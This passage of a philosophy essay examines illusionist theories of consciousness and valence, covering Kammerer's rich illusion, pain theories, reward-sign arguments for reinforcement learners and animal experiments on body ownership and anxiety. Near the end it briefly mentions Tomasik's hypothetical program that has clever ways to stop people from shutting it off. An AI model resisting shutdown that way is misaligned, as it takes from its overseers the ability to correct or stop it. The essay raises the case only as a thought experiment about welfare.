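Sparse theories have two advantages, which Kammerer acknowledges. First, it is easy to see why evolution would produce incomplete models, since detail takes energy and processing time, but harder to explain why it would produce special machinery for making false ones. Second, sparse theories avoid a puzzle about meaning. People can represent a golden mountain, although none exists, because gold and mountains do. But if nothing has ever been phenomenal, and phenomenal properties are not built out of real ones, it is unclear how introspection could come to represent them. A false *belief* in them is easier to explain, since its content can come from its connections with other beliefs.

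Kammerer nevertheless argues that the illusion is rich. If it were sparse, people who learned that introspection is incomplete should accept that their experiences are physical as readily as they accept that white light is a mixture, but they are much more reluctant. In a survey of 3,226 people, mostly philosophy faculty and graduate students, 27.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is not physical, and 56% accepted or leaned towards physicalism. Only 16% thought that zombies, physical duplicates of people without consciousness, were inconceivable. By contrast, practically no educated adult thinks that a desktop icon is a basic ingredient of the computer.

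The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares an unsettled question with settled ones. Graziano notes that most people rejected Newton's theory of white light at first. But Kammerer, a convinced physicalist, says he still finds it incredibly hard to think of his own experience as physical. Nobody who accepts Newton's theory has that trouble with white light, and this contrast is harder for a sparse theory to explain than the survey result is.

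A defender of Dennett could say that the icons were an imperfect analogy. Kammerer accepts this but asks what the relevant difference is. If people can't help inferring that nothing has been left out, or if introspection represents itself as complete, the illusion is rich after all. Dennett also blamed the illusion on philosophical prejudices, mostly inherited from Descartes. Kammerer replies that if argument can remove these prejudices, they don't explain why the illusion persists, and if it can't, they amount to a rich illusion at the level of belief.

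This last reply seems too quick, because a prejudice that argument could remove in principle may still last a lifetime, especially if giving it up would mean revising beliefs about death and the soul. Frankish reports in *Not Disillusioned* that Dennett thinks we should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility of illusion before turning to exotic positions. By the same reasoning, we should see how much omission and stubborn belief can explain before we posit a mechanism that produces errors. Kammerer's argument makes rich theories more plausible, but it doesn't rule out sparse ones.

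Requiring a rich illusion excludes few trivial cases. The faulty memory alert meets the condition because it resists correction and its message is false, not just incomplete.

One could require that the illusion persist despite the system's contrary beliefs, because a system with no beliefs resists correction only trivially. This requirement would exclude the alert if a stored figure is not a belief, but it could also exclude many simple animals.

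Another option is to require that a consciousness illusion attribute a property that nothing has. This draws on Kammerer's contrast with the Müller-Lyer illusion, which gets a length wrong, though things do have lengths, whereas according to illusionists nothing is phenomenal. The alert fails this requirement because memory use really can be above 90%. But suppose the inventory program writes "weight: 0, size: 0, parts: 0" beside its own processor every second, replacing any correction. Every processor has weight, size and parts, so the program has a stubborn, positively false self-model. It would meet the requirement even though it is ordinary office software.

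### Why the illusion seems impossible to doubt

Nothing in the inventory program suggests that it couldn't be mistaken. Kammerer thinks illusionists must explain why people seem to be conscious and also why they find it so hard to accept that this is an illusion. He calls this the illusion meta-problem.

People's strong confidence explains only part of the difficulty. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) notes that he is extremely confident he has two hands but can easily imagine he is hallucinating them. It is much harder to imagine seeming to have an experience of red without having one.

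People can imagine some mistakes about experience. In one example, a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation is told that a razor is about to cut his throat. He feels something on his neck and judges that he is in pain, then realizes that it was an icicle and that he only felt cold. It is easy to understand how he could have judged wrongly, but much harder to understand how everything could have seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain if he was never in pain.

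Kammerer's explanation is that people have an innate theory of mind, which they apply automatically to themselves as well as to others. He summarizes its core in four principles:

1. Things can appear to a subject, correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because the subject is in a passive inner state, which is an experience.
3. What appears is whatever that state resembles more closely than any other state the subject could be in.
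4. An experience of *X* is a state that makes *X* appear.

Let *m*(*X*) be the inner state that most resembles *X*. On this theory, *X* appears to Julie exactly when she is in *m*(*X*). If *X* is a red rose in front of her, *m*(*X*) is a state of Julie and the rose is a flower, so either can occur without the other. That is why everyone understands hallucinations. But suppose *X* is itself an experience, *E*. Nothing resembles *E* as closely as *E* does, so

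$$m(E) = E.$$

An experience therefore appears to Julie if and only if she has it. "It seems to me that I'm in pain, but I'm not" sounds like a contradiction to anyone who thinks in these terms.

Kammerer thinks that the innate theory is false and that no real state works this way. It would be one of several intuitive theories that are badly wrong, like the folk physics in which vacuum cleaners exert a basic force called sucking. He also defines a different sense of "appear", in which something appears to a person if they are briefly disposed to believe in it and their other beliefs cannot remove that disposition. In that sense, experiences can appear without existing, so illusionism is coherent.

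Kammerer presents this as a way the mind might work and does not offer direct evidence for it. He notes that philosophers since Aristotle and Epicurus have thought that perceptions resemble their objects, which may show that the idea is intuitive. An earlier version of the account, part of which Shlegeris's agent implements, assumed that false appearances are impossible. The resemblance principle improves on that version by deriving the impossibility.

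The condition excludes the alert and the inventory program, because neither has a theory of how things appear to it. But a small program can follow the same rule. For example, face-recognition software might identify a photograph by finding the most similar one in its files. It may mistake a stranger for someone in the files. When the new photograph is an exact copy of one in the files, however, and the files contain no duplicates, the closest match is always that photograph, so *m*(*E*) = *E* and the software cannot misidentify it.

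The software follows the rule without representing it as a fact about experience, but Kammerer doesn't think that people explicitly represent the principles either. He suggests that the principles may exist only in how people move from one concept to another. To exclude the software, he would have to say how many connections between concepts a system needs before it has a concept of experience.

### Animals without concepts

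Kammerer's theory is about concepts. It holds that the concept of an experience of red, for example, combines an ability to recognize red with a general concept of experience that belongs to theory of mind. An animal that never thinks about how things appear to anyone would seem to lack that general concept, however well it recognized red.

One of two ways to make the condition less demanding is to treat the introspective representations as preconceptual. Kammerer says in a note that a view similar to his could do this, with some complications, but he doesn't develop the idea. It isn't obvious what would replace the inference from "this appears to me" to "this is so".

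The other way is to explain the sense of certainty differently. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, notes that people can check some of their judgments but not others. Someone who thinks that a tomato is red can look at it again. But a second look only produces a new seeming, so it can't show that the tomato didn't *seem* red the first time. The person also can't introspect on the process that classified their state as the red kind. Shabasson speculates that people treat a type of judgment as infallible if they have no way of checking it and no disposition to try. He places this mechanism in a sealed-off part of the brain, so a brain scan might change someone's belief that they are infallible without changing their intuition that they are.

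An animal could easily have the same asymmetry. A bird that mistakes a stick for a snake can look again, but probably nothing in the bird checks whether the stick seemed like a snake. The trouble is that even a simple system can fail to doubt something. A robot, for example, may retake an odd reading from its distance sensor but never check its own status flags. Shabasson requires more than a lack of doubt, namely a disposition to judge that one can't be wrong, and holds that the illusion consists in a disposition to draw unconscious false inferences about one's sensory states. It isn't clear that a bird has either disposition.

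So an animal without concepts probably can't meet Kammerer's condition as he states it, and if the condition is weakened enough for the animal to meet it, the robot may meet it too. It may be better to leave the condition out of a moral criterion. The innate theory explains why people who consider illusionism find it absurd. A dog never considers illusionism, so if it has the illusion of pain, that illusion doesn't need protection from philosophical doubt. Newborn babies don't consider illusionism either, and a criterion that excluded them would fail the companion test of including the creatures that almost everyone agrees count.

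### Faces, hands and awareness

The inventor of the memory alert raised a more general doubt about singling out one kind of content. When someone sees Jennifer Aniston, the parts of the brain that recognize faces do a lot of processing and then send out a short summary, in effect "this is Jennifer Aniston". The rest of the brain acts on the summary without access to the details. The inventor asked why this simplified model of a face should be completely unimportant if a simplified model of attention is extremely important.

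The illusionist in that discussion doubted that recognizing a face involves the relevant kind of illusion, but thought that a sense of owning one's body might. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand in time with a person's hidden hand, and many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Researchers have tried a version on rodents, using rubber tails. The inventor of the alert did not see why "this hand is mine" should be more relevant to consciousness than a judgment about a face.

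The conditions on content separate these cases to some extent.

| Condition | "This is Jennifer Aniston" | "This hand is mine", about a rubber hand | "I am aware of this apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depicts the system itself | No | Yes, its body | Yes, its processing |
| Positively wrong | Only if it is someone else | Yes | Yes, on a rich theory |
| Attributes a property that nothing has | No | No | Yes, on a rich theory |
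| Seems impossible to be wrong about | No | No | Yes |

The face summary is not a consciousness illusion because it is about somebody else and is usually true. The rubber-hand judgment is about the person's own body, but it is wrong about a relation that people do have to their hands, so its error is more like the Müller-Lyer illusion. Only the third judgment misdescribes the system's own processing in the way illusionists have in mind.

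This answers the question about definitions, but someone could accept every entry in the table and still wonder why the last column matters so much morally. The difference between the columns may also be small. Graziano thinks the attention schema may be an extension of the body schema, since attention, like the body, moves around and takes hold of things. On that view, "this is mine" and "I am aware of this" both relate a simplified self to an object.

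Other judgments cross the first line of the table. Dennett discusses the cuteness of babies, which seems to be a simple property of the baby but is really its capacity to produce certain reactions in us. Like the judgment about Jennifer Aniston, "This baby is cute" is about someone else, but it presents the observer's own reactions as a feature of the world. Nobody thinks that a creature counts morally because it makes this mistake about babies, so projecting one's reactions onto the world can't be enough either.

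### Many illusions instead of one

The conditions so far assume a single illusion of consciousness. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga questioned this in a 2016 commentary on Frankish's paper, drawing on research with split-brain patients, in whom surgery has cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They suggested that the illusion of consciousness may consist of many modular illusions. One system might produce the illusion of redness, another the illusion of sound, and others the illusions of pain or body ownership.

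Graziano's and Kammerer's theories are more unified. For Graziano, the same kind of model depicts attention to an apple, a sound or a memory. For Kammerer, every concept of a perceptual experience contains the same general concept of experience. If either is right, damage to the shared mechanism should weaken the illusion across all the senses. If the illusions are modular, a patient might lose the illusion for color and keep it for sound. Testing this would require someone who still sorted and named colors normally but no longer had any inclination to say that seeing them felt like something. Ordinary color blindness after a brain injury wouldn't be enough, because it removes the processing of color along with any illusion about it.

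If consciousness illusions are modular, an octopus might have one about touch but none about color, and each half of a split brain might have its own set. We could then no longer expect a yes or no answer to whether an animal has *the* illusion. We would need a separate criterion for each type of illusion, and each type could have its own trivial instances and borderline cases.

We would also have to decide which illusions matter. Suppose a machine misrepresents its processing of red as an ineffable inner glow, has no other illusions, and doesn't care whether it ever sees red again. It would satisfy most of the conditions on content, but it is hard to say how anyone could make things better or worse for it.

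## What counts as a valence illusion

Nothing seems good or bad to the machine with the inner glow of red. A state in which something does seem good or bad could have at least three different contents. When someone touches a hot pan, their brain might represent "this is bad" (an evaluation), "get this to stop" (a command), or "I care about avoiding pain" (a reflective thought, because it is about the person's own concerns).

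The illusionist in the online discussion thought that an evaluation or a command could be enough for a valence illusion, without the reflective thought. This seems right, because a newborn with a burnt hand presumably has no thoughts about what it cares about, and a criterion that required such thoughts would exclude babies.

### Evaluations and commands

A typical pain has a sensory part, such as a burning feeling in the left thumb, and an unpleasant part. Evaluativists think the unpleasant part represents damage to the thumb as bad. Imperativists think it is an instruction to do something about the damage.

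In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), David Bain defends evaluativism by asking why pain gives people a reason to act. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that is off. The man doesn't expect to enjoy the sound and sees no other point in turning them on. His disposition explains why he does it but gives him no reason to. If the unpleasantness of a scalded foot were only an inclination to end the pain, lifting the foot out of the bath would be equally pointless. Bain thinks it has a point because the pain represents the state of the foot as bad.

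Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reaches a similar view from the science of learning. The brain raises its stored value for apples when one tastes better than expected and lowers it when one tastes worse. It also chooses between options by comparing their expected values. Carruthers argues that representations of value explain both processes and that commands would add nothing. He also points out that people can't help staring at a gruesome accident, which would be odd if their horror were an instruction to have less of the experience.

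The best-known command theory of pain is Colin Klein's. In *Imperativism* (2015), Klein writes that a dull ache in his left ankle expresses only something like "Don't put weight on me!" As Carruthers notes, Klein doesn't offer this as an account of why pain is bad, but other imperativists try to explain that. On Barlassina's theory in *Valence* (2021), an unpleasant experience issues the command "Less of me!", whereas Martínez, in *Imperative Transparency*, holds that the command is about the threat to the body, not the pain. The main attraction of these theories is that a command seems to lead straight to action, while a description seems to move only someone who already wants something.

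Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, add an argument that is also an objection to evaluativism. They say that, as a rule of thumb, a mental state is a description if it carries more information about the world than about what the animal will do next, and a command if it carries more about behavior. They discuss a 1976 experiment in which people rated how pleasant different temperatures felt. The ratings depended on body temperature, with warmth feeling pleasant to people who were too cold and unpleasant to people who were too hot.

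In a simplified version of the argument, a bather is equally likely to be too cold or too hot, and the water is equally likely to be warm or cool. The water feels pleasant if it is warm and the bather is cold, or if it is cool and the bather is hot. If we know only that the water feels pleasant, we can't tell whether it is warm or cool, or whether the bather is hot or cold, because both combinations are equally likely. But if bathers stay in pleasant water and leave unpleasant water, we can predict that the bather will stay.

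An evaluativist can reply that the feeling also represents whether the water is good for the bather. Martínez and Barlassina answer that this supposed property is just a list of unrelated combinations, and that brains don't represent such lists. Their answer is not very convincing here, because in all the pleasant combinations the water is bringing the body back towards its normal temperature, which is a single relation that matters a great deal for survival.

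Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, illustrates a problem for imperativism with a five-year-old who orders a parent to go to bed without dinner. The parent receives the command but has no urge to obey it and needn't find it unpleasant, so receiving a command is not the same as having an urge or feeling bad. Imperativists could say that the brain's own commands are special, but then the comparison with ordinary commands no longer explains anything.

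A criterion for valence illusions could be neutral by accepting either content, but it would then have to deal with the trivial instances of both.

### A variable, a worm and a game character

Muehlhauser describes a four-line program that sets a variable called "my_pain" to 0, then keeps adding 1 and printing the result as its current pain level. A second version calls the variable "my_pleasure", and a third counts "flibbertygibbets". Apart from the printed words, the computer carries out the same instructions each time. Muehlhauser doesn't care about any of these programs, and it is hard to see why anyone would, since only the name connects the variable to pain.

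The signals in a nematode are different because their connections matter. If someone swapped the worm's signals for food and for a harmful chemical, it would crawl towards the chemical and away from the food. The inventor of the memory alert thought that the activation of a worm's escape muscles could be an extremely basic representation of a command to avoid something, and that a simple punishment signal could be an equally basic representation that something is bad. Such states seemed almost completely unimportant to the inventor in the very simplest systems. But the inventor saw only differences of degree between those systems and people, and compared the two to an emoticon and the Mona Lisa. An artist could draw any number of increasingly detailed pictures in between, and nothing fundamentally new would appear at any particular picture.

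The illusionist thought that a worm's escape might be a mere response. A video game character can switch between exploring and defensive modes when some simple event occurs, and the illusionist saw no moral value in that. Some chemical messengers in simple animals may have a similar effect, except that they shift the animal's behavior gradually, by changing how responsive many neurons are. The illusionist doubted that even learning from harm or entering a fearful-looking state showed that an animal represents anything as bad, but admitted that it wasn't clear what would show this.

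The rule of thumb about information helps a little. Martínez and Barlassina count signals that control particular movements as commands, because such signals carry a lot of information about behavior and little about the world. So the signal to the worm's escape muscles is a command. But they also say that "get less of this" specifies what to achieve and leaves open which movements to make, whereas "contract these muscles" specifies a movement but no goal. So the muscle signal is probably the wrong kind of command for a valence illusion.

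A better candidate would be a state that lasts until the harm is gone and can trigger different movements. Suppose one persistent signal makes a worm back away from a chemical, turn if something blocks its path, and burrow if turning fails. That signal would be much closer to "get this to stop". But a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a chair does something similar when it tries one maneuver after another until its bumper is free.

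### Why a minus sign is not enough

The simplest candidates for evaluations are reward signals. A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, where a reward is just a number it receives after each step. A reward of −8 may seem to represent something as bad, and a reward of +5 to represent something as good.

Suppose a robot gets 5 per step if it stays on its charger and 2 per step if it wanders around, and that the task never ends. Programmers usually make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, so the value of a situation is

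$$V = r_0 + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.9^2\,r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the next reward, $r_1$ the one after that, and so on. Staying on the charger is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and wandering is worth 20.

Now the programmer subtracts 10 from every reward. This lowers every value by

$$10 + 9 + 8.1 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100.$$

The charger is now worth −50 and wandering −80. The charger is still better by 30, so the best policy is the same and the robot behaves as it did before, even though all of the rewards have changed from positive to negative. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) points out that the agent can't detect any essential difference between two such problems. Tomasik concludes on Reducing Suffering that the sign of a reward can't be what distinguishes pleasure from pain.

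This reasoning fails if the task can end early, because the subtraction then takes more from a long run than a short one. Suppose the robot also has an off switch and receives nothing once it is switched off.

| Option | Value before | Value after subtracting 10 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 50 | −50 |
| Wander | 20 | −80 |
| Press the off switch | 0 | 0 |

Before the change, the robot would never press the switch, whereas afterwards it would do so immediately. Even here, its choice depends on how the rewards compare with ending the task, not on whether they are negative. If the programmer also attached a penalty of 100 to the switch, the robot would go back to its charger, although every available reward would be negative.

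One way to restore a meaningful sign is to call a situation bad for a system if the system would rather have nothing at all. Tomasik considers this zero point for human experience in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) but isn't satisfied with it. He would still feel pain and pleasure as different if he knew exactly when he would die, and a simple learning program has no concept of death.

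The answers also depend on how one asks. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, describes a pilot study in which philosophy students received ten phone signals a day for a week. At each signal, they decided whether to include the moment just before it in an eternal afterlife made up of repeated moments from their lives. They chose about 31% of the moments. When asked only whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, they chose just over 28%. Metzinger doesn't treat these figures as significant data. Some students protested that most of their moments were neutral, and a person can easily not want to repeat a moment that wasn't bad.

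Another possible zero point is what the system expected. Reinforcement learners often use a prediction error,

$$\delta = r + 0.9\,V(\text{next situation}) - V(\text{current situation}),$$

which is positive if things turn out better than predicted. Once the robot has learned its new values, subtracting 10 from every reward changes this error by −10 − 90 + 100 = 0, so its sign no longer depends on the programmer's choice of scale. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) identifies positive errors with joy and negative ones with distress.

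The problem is that the errors fade as the system learns what to expect. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* measures happiness in a similar way and proves that expected happiness is zero for an agent that knows its world. For example, a robot that receives a reward of −5 at every step and fully expects it has an error of −5 − 45 + 50 = 0. But chronic pain still hurts even when people know exactly what to expect.

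Brains may not need a zero point. According to Carruthers, largely separate networks handle positive and negative valence, so the brain compares two scales instead of using one scale with a midpoint. Subtracting a constant could not turn pleasure into pain in such a brain, because the signal would have to move to a different network with different effects. This is probably the most promising answer for animals, but it is less useful for excluding simple programs, since a programmer can easily write two variables instead of one.

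Even a meaningful sign would not be enough for an illusion. The illusionist in the online discussion mentioned programs that subtract their average reward from the current one, and doubted that the resulting positive and negative numbers made anything seem good or bad. Researchers have found a zero point in the preferences that language models report, but Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that such evidence does not adequately distinguish valence from mere preferences or value judgments.

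### When people stop minding

A few rare conditions show that people can lose some parts of a normal bad experience and keep others. In pain asymbolia, which is caused by brain damage, for example from a stroke, patients say that a pinprick hurts but doesn't bother them. They may laugh, or turn their hand over so the doctor can prick the other side. On the usual interpretation, they have the sensory part of pain without the unpleasant part. If so, even an accurate and detailed representation of an injury is not by itself a valence illusion.

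Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, proposes instead that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. The pain itself may then be normal. If Klein is also right that pains are commands, an asymbolic patient could receive the command to protect a hand and be indifferent to it, much as the parent is indifferent to the five-year-old. A command would then not be enough for a valence illusion, because nothing would seem to matter to the patient. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind reject the view that asymbolics feel pain without its unpleasant part, but Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find their reasons relatively weak.

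Bain also discusses a stroke patient who seems to have had the opposite condition. Researchers gave him electric shocks on the affected side of his body, strong enough to have hurt on the other side. He called the feeling clearly unpleasant and strongly wanted to avoid it, but denied that it was pain. None of the usual words, such as "burning", fitted it, and he could place it only "somewhere between fingertips and shoulder". This is only one patient, but the case suggests that a person can feel that something is bad with only a very vague idea of what it is.

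Auto-activation deficit affects much more than pain. In the case reports Muehlhauser read, patients seem to be conscious but have almost no feelings or motivation about anything. One spent many days doing nothing, without getting bored, and called it "a blank in my mind". Some can play games if somebody prompts them. Muehlhauser imagines a patient called Joan who loses her queen in a chess game. She can explain that this makes checkmate less likely and that checkmate is still her goal, but she isn't disappointed. His intuition is that nothing bad has happened to her.

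Muehlhauser compares Joan with Phenumb, a character Carruthers invented in 1999. Phenumb has ordinary experiences of sight, sound and pain, but no good or bad feelings about whether he gets what he wants. When he fails, he knows it, may go on wishing that things had turned out differently, and says that something he valued has not come about. Carruthers thought it obvious that Phenumb deserves moral concern. He argued that a frustrated desire is bad mainly because it thwarts a person's agency, and that the unpleasant feelings that usually follow frustrate a further desire not to have them.

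Muehlhauser's first reaction was to agree, but on reflection he leans towards thinking that Phenumb's consciousness does not make him a moral patient if he has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences of any kind. Carruthers's explanation for such doubts was that we try to sympathize with Phenumb by imagining being in his position, but we can only imagine states that feel like something. When we can't find a feeling to sympathize with, we wrongly conclude that there is nothing to be sympathetic about.

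This explanation should worry an illusionist more than Muehlhauser's other readers, because illusionists already think that people misjudge what their own imagination shows them. But part of the disagreement arises because the story doesn't say how failure affects Phenumb. Carruthers suggested that Phenumb might simply be unable to perceive the effects of adrenaline on his nervous system. If that is all, a failure could still dominate his attention and make everything else less attractive. By Carruthers's later theory, on which valence need not be conscious, Phenumb might then have a lot of negative valence that he doesn't feel. If failure has none of these effects, he is much more like Joan, with goals and correct opinions about them. Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire* makes the same distinction, between felt desires and goals.

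Phenumb also shows a problem with relying on reflective content. He can sincerely say "I care about this", which a newborn can't, but people who are sure that a newborn's pain matters disagree about whether Phenumb's disappointments matter.

### Whether it needs a consciousness illusion

Muehlhauser once hurt his ankle while playing sports and didn't notice for about five seconds. He suspects that a video would have shown him favoring the ankle then, as if he were obeying Klein's command not to put weight on it. He doesn't think he cares about those five seconds, although he certainly cares about the pain that followed. An illusionist who shares this reaction might conclude that nothing seems bad to a system unless the system also has a consciousness illusion.

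Metzinger's account of suffering suggests something similar. He lists four necessary conditions for it: conscious experience, a conscious model of oneself, a negative value that has become part of this model, and transparency. Transparency means that the system can't experience its representation *as* a representation, so the awfulness seems real and the system can't distance itself from it. An illusionist would have to replace the first condition, perhaps with a consciousness illusion, but transparency is already much like what illusionists describe. Metzinger adds that transparency requires no beliefs or language, so quite simple animals could have it.

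However, the contents that evaluativists and imperativists propose don't include anything about consciousness. "This is bad" can be about a burnt hand, and on Martínez's view the command is also about the body. "Less of me!" does refer to an experience, but as Carruthers observes, a creature with no concept of a mind could simply point to the experience without describing it. None of these contents depicts the system's processing as private or ineffable. Carruthers attributes valence to almost every creature that can learn what is good or bad for it, including snails, and he thinks it often works unconsciously. For example, a bored proofreader sees the word "island" and starts daydreaming about a holiday. On his account, the memory of the holiday drew the proofreader's attention because it already had positive valence before they were aware of it.

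So what a valence illusion represents doesn't by itself require a consciousness illusion. It's harder to settle whether anything can *seem* to matter without a consciousness illusion. The ankle example is a poor test, because Carruthers thinks urges to move arise separately from valence, and Muehlhauser may have had only the urge. A better test would be a person with obvious negative valence and no consciousness illusion about it, but anyone who can tell us they feel bad has already introspected. Experiments on whether animals detect their own anxiety might help.

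### Whether it is an illusion at all

None of the three contents has to involve a mistake. "This is bad" can be true of a burnt hand or a toothache. "Get this to stop" is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. "I care about avoiding pain" is true of anyone who does.

Evaluations can be wrong. Someone who eats chicken salad and wakes up vomiting may find chicken disgusting for weeks. If a virus caused the vomiting, the disgust misrepresents the chicken, and, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, it may persist after the person learns the truth. But the disgust would be just as unpleasant if the chicken really were poisonous. Similarly, Carruthers describes a depressed person who looks at a blue Mediterranean sky and thinks "Meh!". That may be a poor assessment of the sky, but the person's state would be no better if the sky really were dull.

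The definition of a valence illusion should therefore require only that the state *could* be wrong, not that it is false. This still excludes a response that represents nothing but itself. The definition also shouldn't require the mistaken impression that badness exists independently of anyone's reactions, because a person who gave up that impression would presumably still want the burning to stop.

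The question of what would make such a state right may have no answer for simple systems. Tomasik considers a standard program that finds the shortest route through a network. Things might be going well for the program, because it nearly always reaches its goal and its estimates keep improving, or badly, because it spends almost all of its running time without having found the route. He compares choosing between these interpretations to asking whether a waist-high boulder on a beach is a table or a chair. Adding a tablecloth would make it more like a table, and adding a backrest more like a chair.

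A more sophisticated program may be no easier to classify. Tomasik imagines giving the route-finder a model of itself as an agent with a goal, some understanding of good and bad, and clever ways to stop people from shutting it off. It would then seem to want very much to finish, but he still couldn't say whether it was happy or suffering.

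## Looking for the illusions in animals and machines

Experimenters can't rely on testimony from mice, which can't describe how things seem to them, or from chatbots, which will describe feelings if asked in the right way. They look instead for behavior that would be hard to explain without a particular kind of self-model. What a result shows depends on the criterion for an illusion. Under a wide criterion, a state might only need to represent some condition of the system, or represent something as bad, while having a use and being capable of error. A narrow criterion might require the system to represent its own processing as a simple felt quality, keep doing so despite contrary information, and form beliefs on that basis. Most experiments so far are relevant only to the wide criterion.

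### Rubber tails, paws and arms

Makoto Wada's laboratory introduced a mouse version of the rubber-hand illusion in 2016. A mouse stands in a tube with its own tail out of sight and a rubber tail in view. An experimenter strokes both tails with brushes for about a minute, then grabs the rubber one. If the strokes were synchronized, the mouse is more likely to turn its head or pull back, as if someone had grabbed its own tail.

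The rubber tail effect in mice is real but small. Wada, Shinoda and Uchino (2026), in *Rubber tail illusion is not obvious in SH3 and multiple ankyrin repeat*, scored each reaction to a grab at the tail from 0 (none) to 1 (an immediate turn or retreat). Over eight days, 13 ordinary mice averaged 0.58 for the rubber tail after synchronous strokes and 0.51 after asynchronous ones. A grab at the real tail scored only 0.63. So mice react to a grab at the rubber tail even when the strokes don't match, and matching them adds 0.07. The person who scored the videos didn't know which condition they showed, but the person who did the grabbing did.

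Another laboratory got a more consistent result with a different comparison. Buckmaster, Rathmann-Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Multisensory modulation of body ownership in mice*, compared synchronous strokes with mimed ones, in which the brushes moved a centimeter above the real and fake tails. Fourteen of 15 mice reacted more after the real strokes. But the mimed strokes never touched the mice, and a minute of brushing might make a mouse jumpier whether or not it treats the fake tail as its own.

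Hayatou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, dealt with several of these problems by using machines to do the brushing and track the animals' eyes. Ten mice saw a 3D-printed forelimb while their own was hidden below it. After two minutes of brushing, a sharp object shot towards the artificial limb. The mice glanced at the object whether or not the brushing had been synchronous, but about a second later they looked towards it again only if it had been. This difference was much weaker when a white block replaced the limb, and without any brushing the mice hardly reacted to the threat. Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* reports a similar effect with a fake octopus arm.

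None of this shows that a mouse feels that the limb is its own. Even in people, the behavioral signs can mislead. The usual sign is that people judge their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. Rohde, Di Luca and Ernst (2011), in *The Rubber Hand Illusion*, found that this shift can occur without the feeling of ownership, so the shift alone is not evidence of the feeling. The neuroscientist Tamar Makin, in Live Science's *'Rubber paw illusion'*, calls the subjective sense of ownership arguably the most critical part of embodiment and the most inaccessible in animals that can't speak.

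The experiments do support the more modest claim that mice have a model of their own bodies and that an experimenter can make it wrong. That may be enough for a wide criterion that accepts any mistaken self-model. It does not meet a narrow criterion, because the model misplaces a body part and does not represent anything about the mouse's processing. It is also unclear whether the mistake resists correction. In the rubber hand illusion, people know that the hand is rubber but still feel that it is theirs. A mouse that had chewed the rubber tail beforehand and still flinched more after synchronous strokes would be closer to the human case.

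### Pigs that press a lever when they are anxious

Body ownership has no obvious connection to anything seeming bad. An experiment in which animals signal their own anxiety is a better place to look for valence. Carey and Fry (1995), in *Evaluation of animal welfare by the self-expression of an anxiety state*, trained four young pigs with pentylenetetrazole, a drug that makes people anxious at doses too low to cause convulsions. Each pig had two levers. After an injection of salt water, it got food by pressing the two levers alternately, 20 times each. After the drug, only one lever gave food.

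Carey and Fry then exposed the undrugged pigs to things they might meet on a farm or at a slaughterhouse. During these tests, pressing either lever produced a reward, so the pigs had no new incentive to favor the drug lever. If they favored it, their state presumably resembled the one the drug had caused.

| Situation | Pigs that favored the drug lever |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wooden floor | 3 of 4 |
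| Rubber ball in the food bowl | 2 of 3 |
| Cold (5°C) | 2 of 4 |
| Meeting two strange pigs | 2 of 4 |
| Smell of urine from a sow in heat | 2 of 4 |
| Smell of a freshly killed pig | 2 of 4 |
| Smell of a strange boar | 1 of 3 |
| Twenty minutes in a trailer | 1 of 3 |
| Recording of a barking dog | 1 of 3, after all three had stopped pressing |
| Smell of thymol | 0 of 4 |

Dimmer or differently colored light had no effect either, and nor did a recording of ordinary barn noise. The pattern makes sense, but the statistics are weaker than they look. Carey and Fry applied a chi-square test to the number of presses, and presses came in runs of 20. Suppose a pig completes ten runs and, instead of alternating perfectly, makes six on the drug lever and four on the other. That is 120 presses against 80, which gives

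$$\chi^2 = \frac{(120-100)^2}{100} + \frac{(80-100)^2}{100} = 8,$$

a result that the test rates as less than a 1 in 200 chance, although moving a single run to the other lever would produce it. The design has another weakness. A calm pig alternates and an anxious one stays put, so a pig that was merely too flustered to alternate might look anxious, though it should settle on the wrong lever about half the time.

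Even if the pigs were detecting something the drug and the strange pigs had in common, it could have been a racing heart. Carey and Fry argue that the cue is anxiety rather than general arousal or the aura before a seizure, partly because in earlier work, pigs that expected a mild electric shock also chose the drug lever. But a pig's heart may also race when it expects a shock.

The research on rats is more extensive and has the same ambiguity. Rats trained to choose one lever when given the same drug also choose it when they meet a cat, and drugs that relieve anxiety stop them from using the trained drug as a cue. Rats trained to signal an alcohol hangover give the same signal during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their day, which is roughly jet lag. Those states have very different causes, so the rats can't be recognizing a particular chemical, but they could be recognizing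 a shared symptom, such as weakness or an upset stomach.

*The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior Is Associated with Functional Engagement of the Anterior Insula in Male Rats* describes a way to study the brain during such a task. Over 44 days, 42 rats learned to choose between levers using either a drug state or a visual signal, and the anterior insula was more involved when the cue was the drug state. The human insula handles signals from the body, among other things, so this result is consistent with a rat noticing either its heartbeat or its fear.

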